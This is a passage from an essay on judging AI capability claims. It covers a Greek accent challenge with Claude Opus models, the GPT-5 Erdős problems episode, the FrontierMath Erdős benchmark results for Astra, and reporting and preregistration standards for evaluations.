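Opus 4.7 meets the first three standards much more easily. With adaptive thinking on, it completed the exercise from a plain prompt, so informed help cannot explain the result. Other people also got correct answers from it, which suggests the success can be repeated, although nobody published how many attempts succeeded and failed.

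The result also bears on the dispute about whether the exercise was fair. Opus 4.7 worked out the required accents from the same text that participants had, and GPT-5.4 Pro did so with a slightly reformatted word list. The text therefore contained enough information for a capable solver to find the answer Filan wanted.

It is much less clear what changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Filan doubted that Anthropic had specifically trained the new model on Greek. His two guesses were the new tokenizer and greater general ability.

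Anthropic confirms that the tokenizer changed. The programmer Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes the company's estimate that the same text takes 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the kind of content. Filan thought splitting the text more finely might separate the accents from the letters around them.

The reader who compared the two tokenizers found almost no such difference in Greek. Both split γράμματά into the same five pieces (γ, ρά, μ, ματ and ά). The visible pieces also matched for every pair of words the reader tried that differed only in having an acute or a grave accent, and for pairs with the accent correctly and incorrectly placed before "is". This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate, since its range starts at 1.0 and so allows for some text that the new tokenizer splits no more finely.

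The comparison counts against Filan's first guess but is not conclusive. The reader did not explain how they obtained the divisions, and some tokens in the output were hidden. Two models can also learn different things about the same pieces. The underscores might also matter, since Opus 4.7 treats the three that mark a gap as one token and Opus 4.6 treats them as two. Anyone could test this by replacing the underscores with a word such as "GAP" and running both models again.

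Filan also noticed that Opus 4.7 was better at spotting wrong vowel-length marks in his Latin, which Opus 4.6 and earlier models never noticed. This improvement could help decide between his guesses. He took it as a sign of a more general skill with the marks of ancient languages, and thought the tokenizer was a plausible cause. The reader's comparison covered only Greek, so the tokenizer could still explain the Latin result. But a model that reasons more carefully would probably improve in both languages.

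Longer reasoning is a third possible explanation. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the new model thinks more at higher effort levels. Opus 4.7 failed when Filan mistakenly ran it without adaptive thinking and succeeded with it, which supports this explanation. But Opus 4.6 failed even with extended thinking, so being allowed to reason was not enough for the older model. An evaluator could compare the two models after similar amounts of reasoning, using the same gap markers and repeated runs.

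The evidence that Opus 4.6 could have done the exercise comes from its own outputs. Opus 4.7's success, whatever its cause, does not show this.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

People who claim that AI has solved open problems in mathematics often make the same jump from one output to a broad ability. Many of these claims concern the many hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began cataloguing these problems on a website in 2023.

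In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called the claim a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published.

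The misunderstanding came from the word "open". The Decoder explains that Bloom marked a problem "open" on his website when he personally did not know a solution. Mathematicians had been rediscovering old solutions before GPT-5 did. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier.

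GPT-5's output was correct, and finding forgotten papers is useful. An evaluator could fairly have counted ten successes in a test of literature search. But as evidence that GPT-5 could prove new theorems, the finds had the most basic kind of contamination, because the solutions were already in print.

Some criticism went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. But the mathematician Mark Sellke, who reported the finds before Weil did, had described the problems only as "listed as open", and Bloom's complaint was about how people at OpenAI described the result.

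### The missing failures

By the summer of 2026, AI systems had produced new results, including a solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question of Erdős's about points in the plane. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such achievements an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. A single correct proof is enough to support this claim, which is the first in the table.

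On 1 August, OpenAI announced results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it tried, how much human guidance the model received, or what the failed attempts cost. Ten successes could mean a success rate of 50% if OpenAI tried 20 problems in total, or 1% if it tried 1,000.

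Other models soon reproduced at least one of the results. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that Sol and Fable, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, proved the existence of nonsofic groups through their ordinary chat interfaces. (These are algebraic structures that cannot be approximated by finite ones in a certain way.)

This resembles the informed success with Opus 4.6. The people prompting Sol and Fable may have given no hints about the proof, but they knew which problem to choose and that a model could solve it, which saves a lot of effort. The later successes suggest that the ability was not unique to Astra, but they do not show that anyone would have found it in Sol or Fable without being told which problem to try. If the chat interfaces could search the web, the models might have found the published proof.

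### A fixed set of open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to replace such announcements with a controlled test. Their criticisms of the announcements came largely from Terence Tao, who had complained in a lecture that companies announce successes but not failures, and that they often leave out the costs, the extent of human guidance and how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom added that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

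Bloom selected the 68 problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 then open on his website. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human help or internet access. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a program checked the proof.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

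The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the software around it. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
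| 548 | Trees contained in graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Two out of 68 is the success rate of a fixed procedure, the benchmark run, which cost about $20,000. A team reached five out of 68 by spending more and trying again, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Quoting five out of 68 as Astra's score would more than double its success rate and leave out most of the cost.

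The evidence that the five proofs are correct is very strong, provided that the Lean statements express the intended questions. Bloom reviewed the statements that the team had translated by machine, but Epoch AI acknowledges that errors may remain. Settling a formal statement does not always resolve the original problem. In an earlier project, a program settled nine formal statements covering seven Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved. In one, the answer depended on what "density" meant.

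Repeated attempts support the second claim for problems 74 and 126. After a first look, the researchers found three distinct arguments among the six solutions to problem 74 and three among the four to problem 126, which makes it less likely that Astra was reproducing one proof from its training data. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, so its success rate on them is very uncertain.

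The third claim is also well supported, because nobody had a solution to draw hints from. The October 2025 episode is a reason to be careful about calling a problem "open", particularly since the models had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. But mathematicians had studied most of these problems intensively for decades, so a forgotten solution is less likely than it would be for an obscure problem.

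The headline scores are weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. A model with no successes in 68 independent tries could still have an average success rate of up to about 4.3% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/68)), which is higher than Astra's 3%. Astra's repeated attempts are stronger evidence. It solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models each tried both problems once and failed.

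Astra's failures are harder to interpret than those of Filan's participants. An open problem has no positive control, so when Astra failed, nobody could say whether any available method would have worked. Of the 63 problems it never solved, Astra completed two to five attempts on 56, averaging about three. Three failures on one problem only rule out a success rate above 63%.

The format may also have hidden some successes. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems and run out of money while formalising it.

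First Proof, a separate project, supplies the missing control by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so every problem is known to have a solution. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of ten problems. The drawback is that expert referees had to mark the proofs by hand.

Later solutions can also make old failures more informative. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Astra had failed to solve 12 of those 17 in the earlier attempts, and those failures can no longer be explained by the problems having no provable answer. But future models may have the new proofs in their training data, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training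 data ended.

None of this establishes general mathematical ability. Bloom chose the problems partly by taste, and seven of them concern the same kind of number set. The test also measures whether a model can solve problems posed by others, while much of a mathematician's work is finding the right question.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge how much a result shows only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Evaluators who follow it would report, among other things, the exact model version, elicitation methods, number of runs, uncertainty, how graders worked and how much they agreed. They would also state what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered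 those conditions in advance.

Most of these items apply equally well to Greek homework. But none of the criteria in the standard's summary checklist covers what the prompt writers knew, so a blinded test needs extra items. The table compares the extended list with what Filan published, though he was running an informal challenge and never claimed to follow a reporting standard.

| What to disclose | What Filan published |
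|---|---|
| Model version and settings for each attempt | The intended model, but not the settings for each submission |
| Number of participants, attempts and successes, by model | An approximate total for submissions, with no breakdown |
| What participants knew, and how the evaluator checked | The eligibility rules, but no account of how he applied them |
| Prompts, transcripts and stopping rules | Some attempts, which participants had posted themselves |
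| Default results and positive controls, with the number of runs | A description of both, without counts |
| Marking rules and disputed cases | The accent rules and one objection, but not the full answer |
| Changes to the plan | Dated notes on the original post, and a later explanation about Opus 4.7 |
| Results that would change the conclusion | None stated beforehand |

The missing breakdown by model matters most, because without it nobody can do the zero-success calculation properly. Filan had a good reason to withhold the full answer. For dangerous information, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body see the sensitive details and publish a statement about them. A classicist could have done the same for Filan's answer key.

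McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. An evaluator could score well by disclosing everything about a badly designed challenge. An evaluator who discloses only after the test can also choose which results to emphasise.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, addresses that weakness with a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance. The evaluator sets the goals, designs the test, plans the work, and registers all three before running the test. The plan can change, but the evaluator must document and justify each change. Readers can then tell a result the test was designed to measure from one that someone noticed afterwards.

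The Erdős test shows how to report a deviation. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the researchers tracked its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra actually cost about twice as much, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. The researchers recalculated the costs and removed one solution, to problem 1, from the benchmark score because it had cost $405. They also noted that the correction was imperfect because the model had planned its work around the wrong budget.

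Filan could have registered a plan for his challenge that specified whether a newer model would count, how many attempts he would accept, and what he would conclude if nobody succeeded. He could not have published the whole plan at the start, because a prediction that Opus 4.6 would fail on accents would have revealed the difficulty. An evaluator in that position can publish the eligibility and counting rules at the start, leave the rest with an independent person, and release it with the results.
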